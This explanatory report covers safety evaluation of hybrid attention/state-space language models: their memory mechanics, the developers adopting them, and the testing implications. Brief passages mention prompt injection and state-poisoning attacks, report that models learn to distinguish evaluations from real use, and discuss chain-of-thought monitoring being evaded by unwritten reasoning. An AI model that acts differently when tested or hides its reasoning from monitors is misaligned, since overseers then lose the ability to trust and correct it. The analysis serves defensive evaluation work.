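# Safety Evaluation of Hybrid Attention and State-Space Language Models

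## How hybrid models work and what a safety evaluation covers

A hybrid language model is a large language model that combines two ways of using earlier text. Its attention layers keep a stored entry for every earlier token (a word or part of a word). Its recurrent layers compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which they update at each new token. For years nearly every large language model was a Transformer, a design that relies on attention alone to use earlier text. Several developers have since replaced most of the attention layers with recurrent ones, in models including Jamba, Nemotron 3, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, mainly because attention needs a lot of computation and memory on long texts.

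Safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually before release. Its common methods developed alongside the Transformer, and they may or may not suit a model with a different kind of memory. Following a token through the model helps show which parts of a test this difference could affect.

### From text to a prediction

A language model's basic operation is to compute a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same loop produces essays, refusals and commands to a web browser.

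Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers, 8,192 of them according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on the largest model in that company's hybrid family. The list passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the list but computes a change and adds it on:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the list that arrives at layer l, and f_l is that layer's computation. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens.

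Feed-forward layers process each token separately. Attention layers and recurrent layers carry information between tokens, which a model needs in order to connect a pronoun to the name it stands for. Building a hybrid therefore changes how information moves between tokens, but can leave the feed-forward layers and the residual stream unchanged.

Kimi K3 departs further from the standard design. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the developer Moonshot AI names two architectural updates: a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention, and Attention Residuals, which alter the residual stream. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, each layer receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs, grouped into blocks of layers, instead of the plain sum of all earlier outputs. The weights depend on a vector that the layer learned in training. Safety results for Kimi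 K3 are therefore hard to attribute to the recurrent layers alone.

### Attention and the KV cache

For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the current token needs, the key for what an earlier token can be matched on, and the value for what that earlier token contributes. The layer multiplies the current query with each earlier key to get a score, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs the weighted average of the values. In symbols, the output at position i is

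y_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, with w_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

where j runs over all positions up to i and d is the length of a key.

Suppose a 100,000-token document begins with a password. The attention layer still has the key and value it computed for the password, unchanged. If a later query matches that key strongly enough, the layer puts nearly all its attention weight on the password, however much text lies between them.

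This precision takes a lot of computation and memory. In training, the layer compares every pair of positions, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. In use, the serving software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache grows by one entry per token in every attention layer.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which made recurrent layers competitive for language, describes the tradeoff between attention and recurrence in terms of compression. Attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. A recurrent layer is efficient because its memory is finite, but its effectiveness depends on how well that memory compresses the context.

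### The recurrent update

A recurrent layer of the state-space type follows two equations. The first updates the memory:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

The second computes the layer's output from the updated memory:

y_t = C_t h_t

For token t, the layer takes an input x_t and produces an output y_t. Its recurrent state, h_t, is all that it keeps of the text so far. A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B_t sets how the new input enters the state, and C_t sets how the layer computes y_t from h_t. Once the layer has computed h_t, it can discard h_(t-1), and in ordinary use it does.

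Older state-space models (SSMs) used the same A, B and C for every token. That made training fast, but the layer processed a filler word and a surname in the same way. Gu and Dao illustrate the problem with a toy task called Selective Copying, in which a model has to reproduce marked tokens that lie at random distances among irrelevant ones. A layer that treats every token the same way can handle fixed spacing but has difficulty with random spacing, because the model then has to respond to what each token is.

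Mamba lets the update rule vary with the token by computing B_t, C_t and a step size Δ_t from the current input. The underlying matrix A stays constant after training, but the layer applies it as exp(Δ_t A), so the effective A_t changes from token to token. Because the entries of A are negative, a large step size pushes A_t towards zero, which erases the old state and gives the current token a large weight. A small step size keeps A_t near one, so the state stays almost unchanged and the current token has little effect.

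In Mamba, each number in the state can fade at its own rate. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified this for Mamba-2 by reducing A_t to a single number per head (one of the parallel units within a layer), so everything in a head fades at the same rate. They describe the change as a slight loss of expressive power for much faster training, which also made far larger states practical.

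Small changes in this number greatly affect how much the memory retains. If the number stays at 0.99 for a thousand tokens, about 0.004% of the original content remains, while at 0.9999 about 90% remains. The model computes this number for each token from the input text.

### The delta rule

Linear attention arrives at a similar memory from the other side. It starts from ordinary attention and removes the softmax. Without it, the sum over earlier tokens can be rearranged so that the layer no longer needs each key and value separately, only a running matrix S:

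S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T, with output S_t q_t

Multiplying the matrix v_t k_t^T by the key k_t, scaled to length one, returns the value v_t. A matrix that sums such terms therefore works as a lookup table, with all its entries stored in the same grid of numbers. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that the matrix's dimensions limit how many keys it can hold without interference, so collisions are unavoidable in longer texts.

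An update that only adds causes a second problem. If a document gives a price of 5 and later corrects it to 7, and both statements produce the same key, the plain update adds 7 to the stored 5, and a later lookup returns 12 instead of 7. This example is simplified, since real values are vectors and training determines what the keys represent.

The delta rule fixes this by writing only the difference:

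S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The layer first looks up the value that the memory returns for the current key, here 5. It subtracts this from the new value, 7, and writes the difference, 2, to the memory with a strength β_t between zero and one. The lookup then returns 7 at full strength, or 6 at half strength. Entries under unrelated keys do not change. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026), which describes the whole family in one notation, calls this difference a residual, meaning the part of the new value that the memory does not already predict.

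DeltaNet, the first of these designs, had no quick way to clear out old material, since each token corrects only one association. Mamba-2 had the opposite weakness and could only fade everything in a head at once. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The memory empties when α_t is near zero, and the equation is the pure delta rule when α_t is one. In the price example, an α_t of 0.9 reduces the stored 5 to 4.5. The correction becomes 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so a full-strength write still gives 7.

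Their tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters show why both parts are useful. When asked to retrieve a passkey from a text of about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. On a harder version, which hid a number in about 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet only 18.6%. These are small models without attention layers, so the figures are weak evidence about a large hybrid, but they show that two recurrent layers with the same fixed-size memory can lose very different information.

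*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet by replacing the gate's single α_t with a separate fading rate for each channel of the key. One part of the memory can therefore persist while another fades. Cerruti and colleagues show that when all the rates are equal, the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

| Layer | How old content fades | How new content enters | Usual family |
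|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Each number at its own rate | Added | State-space model |
| Mamba-2 | One rate per head | Added | State-space model |
| Gated DeltaNet | One rate per head | As a correction | Linear attention |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One rate per key channel | As a correction | Linear attention |

The last column is partly convention. Dao and Gu proved that the Mamba-2 update and a form of linear attention with built-in decay compute the same function, with B_t as the key, x_t as the value and C_t as the query. Yang and colleagues describe Mamba-2 as "linear attention with decay". For an evaluator, the third column matters more than the fourth. A finding about what can overwrite a Mamba-2 state is a good reason to examine Gated DeltaNet, but it may not carry over because the delta rule changes what a write does.

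Developers keep some attention layers because a compressed memory is still weak at exact retrieval from long text. Zhang and colleagues report that their hybrid, which keeps some of these layers, still cut the KV cache by up to 75% compared with a full-attention model and generated text up to six times as fast at a context of one million tokens.

### The two memories in numbers

The dimensions that NVIDIA publishes for Nemotron 3 Ultra allow a direct comparison. Each Mamba-2 layer has 256 heads. A head's state is a grid of 64 by 128 numbers, so the layer holds

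256 × 64 × 128 = 2,097,152 numbers

after one token or after a million. An attention layer in the same model stores a key and a value for each of two key-value heads, and each of those vectors has 128 numbers. That comes to

2 × 2 × 128 = 512 numbers per token.

The two layers are the same size at 4,096 tokens, and the recurrent layer is larger below that length. At 1,048,576 tokens, the attention layer holds 536,870,912 numbers, 256 times as many as the recurrent layer, which still represents the whole text with its original two million numbers.

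The attention layer in this comparison already stores relatively little per token, because its 64 query heads share just two sets of keys and values. If every query head had its own set, the layer would store 16,384 numbers per token, and the two layers would store the same amount at 128 tokens.

Across the whole model, NVIDIA puts the point where the KV cache and the recurrent state take up equal memory at about 64,000 tokens, with 8 bits per number in the cache and 32 in the state. This is longer than the context at which one attention layer's cache and one Mamba-2 layer's state hold the same count of numbers. The difference in precision accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of roughly four is what one would expect if the model had about four Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer.

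The memory is also not strictly constant once a company serves the model to users. A server can cut a KV cache back to any earlier token because the old entries are still there, but it can restore an earlier recurrent state only if it saved a copy. This matters for prefix caching, in which a server reuses its work on an opening that many requests share, and for speculative decoding, in which a small draft component proposes several tokens and the main model rejects the bad ones. NVIDIA handles both by taking snapshots of the state. SemiAnalysis reports that, for Kimi K3, the serving program vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts, so total memory grows slowly with the text.

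Storing a recurrent state at low numerical precision introduces rounding errors that carry into later updates, whereas a rounding error in a KV cache stays in the entry where it occurred. NVIDIA measured the effect on Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model in the same family as Ultra. Compared with a 32-bit state, an 8-bit floating-point state with ordinary rounding lowered mean accuracy by 4.68% and made answers 25.17% longer. A 16-bit format with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with odds set by the remainder, showed practically no loss, and NVIDIA chose it for the Ultra release. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following and long texts, but not refusals. Whether the 8-bit format would also change refusals is an open question that would be easy to test.

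### What the tests examine

Most of the public evidence on a model's safety appears in model cards and system cards. A model card is the developer's summary of a model's design, intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and focuses on safety tests and safeguards. Both mostly report what evaluators found by examining the model's outputs, though a system card may also include work on the model's internals.

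Capability tests give a model tasks and score its outputs. The ones that matter for safety measure abilities a malicious user could exploit, such as breaking into a computer network or planning work with a dangerous pathogen, so a high score is a warning. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlights such evaluations alongside threat modelling and incident reporting.

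Refusal tests also look at outputs. Evaluators send a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many the model declines. Careful tests add harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that break the model's safeguards instead of working from a fixed list. They may reword a forbidden request until it succeeds, or try prompt injection, which hides an instruction in a web page or document that the model has to read. An attacker who has the model's weights can use its internals to construct an attack, but evaluators still judge success by what the model writes or does.

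Unlike the rest of a safety evaluation, interpretability examines the model's internals, so the architecture affects which methods work. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers in the residual stream to detect, for example, whether the model is processing a harmful request. They also alter those numbers and observe how the answer changes. A tool that inspects attention weights needs an attention layer, but a probe on the residual stream might work on a hybrid without changes.

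Tests on outputs run on any system that returns text, so an evaluator can give the same thousand requests to a Transformer and a hybrid and compare the scores. But these tests don't take a model's design into account, and a score covers only the conditions that the test created. If a hybrid behaved differently only after 200,000 tokens of unrelated material, a refusal test made of single sentences would not reveal it.

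Output tests also have a weakness that applies to every architecture. Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the report of the same name, lists among its findings that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use. A good score may therefore show little more than how a model behaves when tested. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, distinguishes system evaluation from verification, the work of establishing that a system does what its specification requires. Passing tests is evidence that a system meets its specification, but does not establish it.

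Any of these methods can be architecture-specific if the test is designed around how the model works. For example, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) presents a benchmark built around short phrases meant to overwrite a recurrent state. Running an ordinary refusal test on a hybrid model does not make the test architecture-specific.

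### Four questions for a developer's documents

Outsiders can learn about most developers' testing only from public documents. They can use four questions to determine how fully a set of documents accounts for the recurrent layers.

1. **Do they describe the recurrent layers?** A useful description names the type of layer and gives the number of recurrent and attention layers. With the dimensions of the state as well, anyone can repeat the memory calculation above.
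2. **Do they report safety results?** A statement that the model received safety training is not a result. A refusal rate on a named test is one.
3. **Is any safety test architecture-specific?** Long-context benchmarks come close, but most of them measure whether a model can find a fact, and not whether it still follows a safety instruction from the start of the text.
4. **Do they state the serving configuration under test?** That means the precision of the weights and of both memories, the serving software with its version, and the way the software saves and restores recurrent states.

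The fourth question matters because two versions of one model can differ in several of these respects at once. For example, when NVIDIA compared the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, it ran the first on vLLM 0.17.1 and the second on vLLM 0.22.0. NVIDIA reported both vLLM versions, so readers can see that precision was not the only change and may not fully explain any gap between the scores.

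A "no" to any of the four questions means that the published documents don't report the test. The developer may still have run it. Developers leave some tests unpublished, sometimes because the details would help an attacker and sometimes because nobody thought the results worth writing up.

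## Which developers use hybrid designs

By December 2026, hybrid designs had become common among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AI21 Labs released Jamba, an early large hybrid with Mamba in seven of every eight layers, in March 2024. NVIDIA, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have since moved their main open model families to hybrids. The largest of these models, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

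The table lists the main releases. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their feed-forward blocks on each token, so the size column gives total parameters, with the parameters active per token in parentheses. The attention column compares attention layers with recurrent ones, excluding separate feed-forward layers. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Developer | Model | Date | Size | Recurrent layer | Attention layers | Context (tokens) |
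|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jamba | Mar 2024 | 52B (12B) | Mamba | 1 in 8 | 256K |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.5 Large | Aug 2024 | 398B (94B) | Mamba | 1 in 8 | 256K |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-H 56B | Mar 2025 | 56B | Mamba-2 | 10 of 64 | 8K |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | 30B (3B) | Mamba-2 | 6 of 29 | 1M |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Jun 2026 | 550B (55B) | Mamba-2 | About 1 in 5 (estimate) | 1M |
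| TII | Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34B | Mamba-2 | Both types in every layer | 256K |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 H-Small | Oct 2025 | 32B (9B) | Mamba-2 | 1 in 10 | 128K |
| Ai2 | Olmo Hybrid | Mar 2026 | 7B | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next | Sep 2025 | 80B (3B) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 | 262K |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | 397B (17B) | Gated DeltaNet | 15 of 60 | 262K, extensible to 1M |
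| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Dec 2026 | 35B (3B) | Linear attention | – | Over 1M |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi Linear | Oct 2025 | 48B (3B) | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 | 1M |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T (104B) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 | 1M |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nov 2026 | – | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93, sparse | – |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | Jul 2026 | 250B (15B) | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 | – |
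| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 320B (18B) | Kimi Delta Attention | 11 of 45, sparse | 1M |

Alibaba and Moonshot use about three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The Qwen3.5 model card from Alibaba's Qwen team lists 15 repeats of a block with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 lists 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 attention layers. NVIDIA uses a smaller share of attention layers in its Nemotron 3 family, and its white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) mentions only "a select few". The figure for Ultra is an estimate based on the text length at which its attention and recurrent memories take up equal space, and it agrees with the layer count of the smaller Nano.

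Three other developers have released smaller hybrids. IBM's Granite 4.0 has nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side within each layer. Olmo Hybrid, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses the same three-to-one pattern as Qwen.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps a gallery of model architectures that gives a rough measure of adoption. His page *attention mechanism distribution* lists 15 models that pair linear-attention layers with ordinary attention, and another 7 with Mamba-type or similar recurrent layers. By comparison, it lists 27 in a group that includes Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, which save computation by letting some attention layers read only recent tokens. The 15 models are not all independent, since six are Qwen models, three belong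 to the Ling family, two are from Moonshot, and one, BTL-3, is a small add-on trained for an existing Qwen model.

### Sparse attention in the newest hybrids

Several releases since August 2026 also switch their remaining attention layers to sparse attention, in which a layer can use any earlier token but reads only a selected subset. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 of K3's recurrent layers and makes the other 24 sparse. For each query, a trained component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 token positions for those 24 layers to read, so no layer in K3.1 Pro attends to every earlier token once a text exceeds that length.

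Z.ai also uses a hybrid design in GLM-5.3-Flash, which was released on 26 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources 'Ox Alpha' model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes it as the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. Raschka counts 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 sparse attention layers in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

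Alibaba previewed its next architecture on the same day with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, describes a new sparse attention scheme in the model, and Raschka's gallery lists the model among the linear-attention hybrids. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on 4 December and also combines linear and sparse attention, according to the model card as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The larger Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's cloud service. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, writes that it shares the smaller model's architecture. That would make Qwen4-Max a hybrid too, but the claim comes from a single press report.

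### Why developers switch

Developers mostly cite efficiency as their reason for using hybrid designs. NVIDIA chose mostly Mamba-2 layers to avoid the overhead of a growing KV cache, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*. The efficiency gain matters most for models that reason at length before answering, because they generate a lot of text.

The dimensions on the Qwen3.5 card show how much memory a hybrid saves. Each attention layer stores a key and a value for two heads of 256 numbers, or 1,024 numbers per token. At the native limit of 262,144 tokens, the memory comes to:

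- 60 attention layers: 60 × 1,024 × 262,144 ≈ 16.1 billion numbers
- the 15 that Qwen3.5 has: 15 × 1,024 × 262,144 ≈ 4.0 billion numbers
- its 45 recurrent layers: 45 × 64 × 128 × 128 ≈ 0.05 billion numbers

The hybrid therefore stores about 75% less than an all-attention version would, which matches the largest saving Moonshot reported for Kimi Linear. The 15 attention layers account for nearly all of what it still stores at that length. That may be why developers are now making those layers more efficient too.

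Measured speed gains are large, but most come from comparing whole models that differ in many ways. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5* (2026), reports that the 397B model generates text 8.6 times as fast as the older Qwen3-Max at a context of 32,000 tokens and 19 times as fast at 256,000. Compared with Qwen3-235B-A22B, it is 3.5 times as fast at the shorter length and 7.2 times as fast at the longer one. Qwen3.5 also activates fewer parameters than the 235B model (17 billion against 22 billion), so some of the gain does not come from recurrent layers. But both ratios roughly double at the longer context, as one would expect if much of the saving came from attention.

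NVIDIA's figures have the same limitation. Nemotron 3 Nano had 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Transformer of similar size, on inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 16,000. NVIDIA tested Ultra with outputs of 64,000 tokens and reported 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5. The smallest gain was over Qwen3.5, the only other hybrid in the comparison. This fits NVIDIA's explanation, though Ultra also has built-in speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by itself.

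Moonshot ran the cleanest comparison, training its hybrid Kimi Linear and a full-attention model with an identical recipe. The hybrid was faster and scored higher on every task Moonshot evaluated, and a difference in training data can't explain that result. However, the result comes from the model's own developer, and the model is about one-sixtieth the size of K3.

Faster generation also helps in reinforcement learning, where a model writes huge numbers of trial answers during training. NVIDIA counts its models' throughput as a significant advantage for this work.

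Another reason to use a hybrid design is to handle long texts. Many Transformers mark each token's position with rotary embeddings, which can fail on texts longer than those in training. NVIDIA omits them because Mamba layers process tokens in order, which already provides information about position. Raschka notes that Kimi K3 also omits position markers. Long contexts remain difficult without them. The Nano base model's score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, fell from 74.48 at 128,000 tokens to 66.02 at 512,000 (the longest texts in its training) and 54.19 at one million.

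### Why MiniMax went back to attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax adopted a hybrid design early and then dropped it. MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule. MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention. It has 62 layers and 229.9 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

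In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, attributes the choice mostly to problems with evaluation. When MiniMax built Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the common benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge and MATH for mathematics. At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts or steps. The team designed a substitute measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun doubts that this settled the matter, writing "Who knows. We haven't run those experiments yet" about whether the measure still predicts real performance at larger scale and whether other weaknesses remain.

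Sun is writing about reasoning, but the lesson also applies to safety evaluation. A hybrid matched a Transformer on every commonly used test and was still worse at something those tests did not measure. Sun gives no scores for the deficit, so outsiders can't tell how large it was. The finding concerns Lightning Attention, and Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention may not share the weakness.

Sun's other objections are practical:

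- **Speed:** Many linear-attention designs spend their time moving data instead of computing, even in training, so the theoretical savings are hard to achieve.
- **Precision:** Linear attention is far more sensitive to rounding, and MiniMax hit serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on an earlier model, M1.
- **Serving:** Prefix caching and speculative decoding both needed new solutions.

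Sun thought the serving problems and the storage of states at low precision were solvable, and other developers have since made progress on them. NVIDIA, for example, has a 16-bit format for the recurrent state. Moonshot's announcement says that Kimi Delta Attention "poses new challenges for conventional prefix caching" and that the company contributed an implementation to vLLM. Caching greatly affects the price of using the model, because Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens but only $0.30 if they are already cached. It reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work are cached. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million tokens, less than a fifth of the uncached price.

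MiniMax, which had earlier replaced linear attention with full attention, switched to sparse attention in its M3 model, released on 1 June 2026. MiniMax reports that at a context of one million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token and generates text more than 15 times as fast. In the company's own comparisons, sparse attention matched full attention on the vast majority of capabilities.

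M4 followed in December 2026, with 2.74 trillion parameters and sparse attention in all 68 attention layers. MiniMax claims that M4 on Huawei chips delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's best hardware, at an output speed of 100 tokens per second. MiniMax took the Kimi figure from SemiAnalysis, so the comparison isn't from a single controlled test. Even so, M3 and M4 show that a developer can reach million-token contexts at high speed without a recurrent state.

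### Frontier models and closed developers

None of the hybrids in the table matches the best systems available in December 2026. Kimi K3 came closest when it was released, but Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that K3's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap varied by task. In Moonshot's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, against 53.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

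Hybrids are at or near the top among open-weight models. In Moonshot's comparison, K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2, the only other open-weight model included, on every benchmark that listed both. K3.1 Pro is K3's successor. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen3.5 are also strong open models, though much smaller. The main challenger, MiniMax's M4, is not a hybrid. MiniMax describes it as the leading Chinese and open-source model on most of the tasks it examined. The company plans to release M4's weights some weeks after launch, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

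Closed developers have disclosed much less in the past. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's architecture in its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Google described the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers in its 2025 report. Both statements concern models several generations old, so they don't show which layers GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 contain.

Even if a current card used the word "transformer", the model might still have recurrent layers. The newsletter article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes K3 as a "Mixture-of-experts transformer, including Kimi Delta Attention layers". Without the second half of that phrase, a reader would take K3 for an ordinary Transformer. To rule out recurrent layers, a developer would have to state what type each layer is, as Moonshot and Alibaba do.

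Observable performance is also an unreliable guide to whether a model is a hybrid. A million-token context or fast, cheap output could come from recurrent layers, but MiniMax gets both from sparse attention. The table omits Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 because their layer types have not been established. Their omission is not evidence that they lack recurrent layers, or that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leave architecture out of their current cards.

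## What the design implies for safety testing

A fixed-size recurrent memory raises two safety concerns. A rule given at the start of a long text might fade from the memory, and the recurrence might let a model do more reasoning than it writes down. Proofs and small synthetic tasks give a first estimate of how serious each concern is, before anyone tests a released model.

### How a rule could fade

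Suppose a recurrent layer multiplies its old state by 0.5 at every token. Six tokens later, 0.5^6 of the original content remains, or about 1.6%. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the general formula, which comes from writing out the update token by token:

h_i = Σ_j (A_i A_(i-1) … A_(j+1)) B_j x_j

Token j adds B_j x_j to the state, and every later token multiplies that contribution by its own A. The system instruction, which sets the model's role and lists what it must refuse, usually comes at the start of a conversation, so its contribution is multiplied the most times.

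A multiplier of 0.5 would make a layer useless for long texts, but trained layers can keep it much closer to one. Small differences still matter, because keeping half of an instruction across 100,000 tokens requires an average multiplier of about 0.999993. The equations don't distinguish a safety rule from other text, so only training can make the layer retain it.

A bank's assistant might be instructed not to reveal account details before an identity check, then read several hundred pages of correspondence before a user asks for a balance. If the rule existed only in a fading state, its effect on the answer would shrink with each page, without warning. In a hybrid, the attention layers could still retrieve the rule if the current query matches it.

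A state can also be too small to store what a task requires. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves a capacity limit for models built only from Gated DeltaNet layers. In the task, the model reads n bits and then a position j. Its answer depends on bit j and on whether the whole string has an odd or even number of ones. The model must compress the string into its state before it reads j. The answers for all n positions would narrow the string down to at most two candidates, so the state must hold at least n − 1 bits. Written reasoning after the question does not help, because it cannot recover bits the state has already lost.

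For a large model, this limit is loose. One Mamba-2 layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra holds two million numbers at 16 bits each, or 34 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a million-token text contains at most about 17 million bits, which a single layer could in principle store. Trained recurrent models lose information well before they reach this limit, so how a layer stores, overwrites and fades content probably matters more than its size.

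### What attention layers recover

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained 8-billion-parameter models at NVIDIA on the same data, with and without attention. In their Phonebook task, a model reads a list of names and phone numbers and then must give one person's number. The models without attention did poorly on this task, however long they were trained.

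Other deficits shrank with more training. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, the pure Mamba-2 model scored 29.19% after 1.1 trillion training tokens, compared with 46.28% for the Transformer. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap was 1.37 points. Testing only after 1.1 trillion tokens would have made the Mamba-2 architecture look much worse than it was.

A few attention layers fixed most of the recall problem. The hybrid in this study had 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers, and it beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks. A version trained for 128,000-token texts did the Phonebook task perfectly on lists of more than 150,000 tokens, but the long-context hybrids struggled with three question-answering tasks that involve several documents. An agent that finds its rule in one document and a conflicting request in another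 faces a similar problem, though this study didn't include tests of rules.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, report a similar pattern on the long-context benchmark RULER:

| Model | 4K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba (no attention) | 68.2 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 (Transformer) | 94.9 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 67.8 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 92.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 85.0 |

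Falcon Mamba comes from a different developer and was trained on different data, so its collapse does not isolate the effect of recurrence. The two Olmo models are closely matched, but the hybrid's 17-point lead at 64,000 tokens overstates the effect of the layers because Ai2 also changed how the hybrid handles token positions. When both models used the same method for extending the context, the hybrid led by 6 points, 76.9 to 70.9.

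Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 4,096 tokens. Ai2 replaced exactly those layers to make the hybrid. The Olmo comparison is therefore between the hybrid and a Transformer in which most layers also had no direct access to early text.

These results are reassuring about explicit recall, but a model has to follow a safety rule even when the user's request does not mention it. The Phonebook prompt names the person whose number the model must find, which makes a matching query easy to form. A user who asks for a bank balance does not mention the rule that the model must check their identity first, so the model has to connect the request to the rule by itself. A high recall score shows only that the rule is still available to the model.

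Sparse attention makes this harder. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, the rule has to be among the positions the indexer selects, which are at most 0.2% of a million-token text.

Some weaknesses of recurrent layers come from parts other than the state. A Mamba layer blends each token with its neighbours in a short convolution before the recurrence. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested small models on matching a sequence of numbers with its reversed copy. The task was easy for transformers but hard for Mamba models. Mamba's performance improved greatly when the researchers let the recurrence read the tokens directly, with position markers, so the convolution was the cause. A test designed only to detect forgetting would miss this kind of problem.

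### Why unwritten reasoning matters

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read it for signs of deception or sabotage, often with the help of another model. This monitoring works best if the monitored model can't do the relevant thinking anywhere else.

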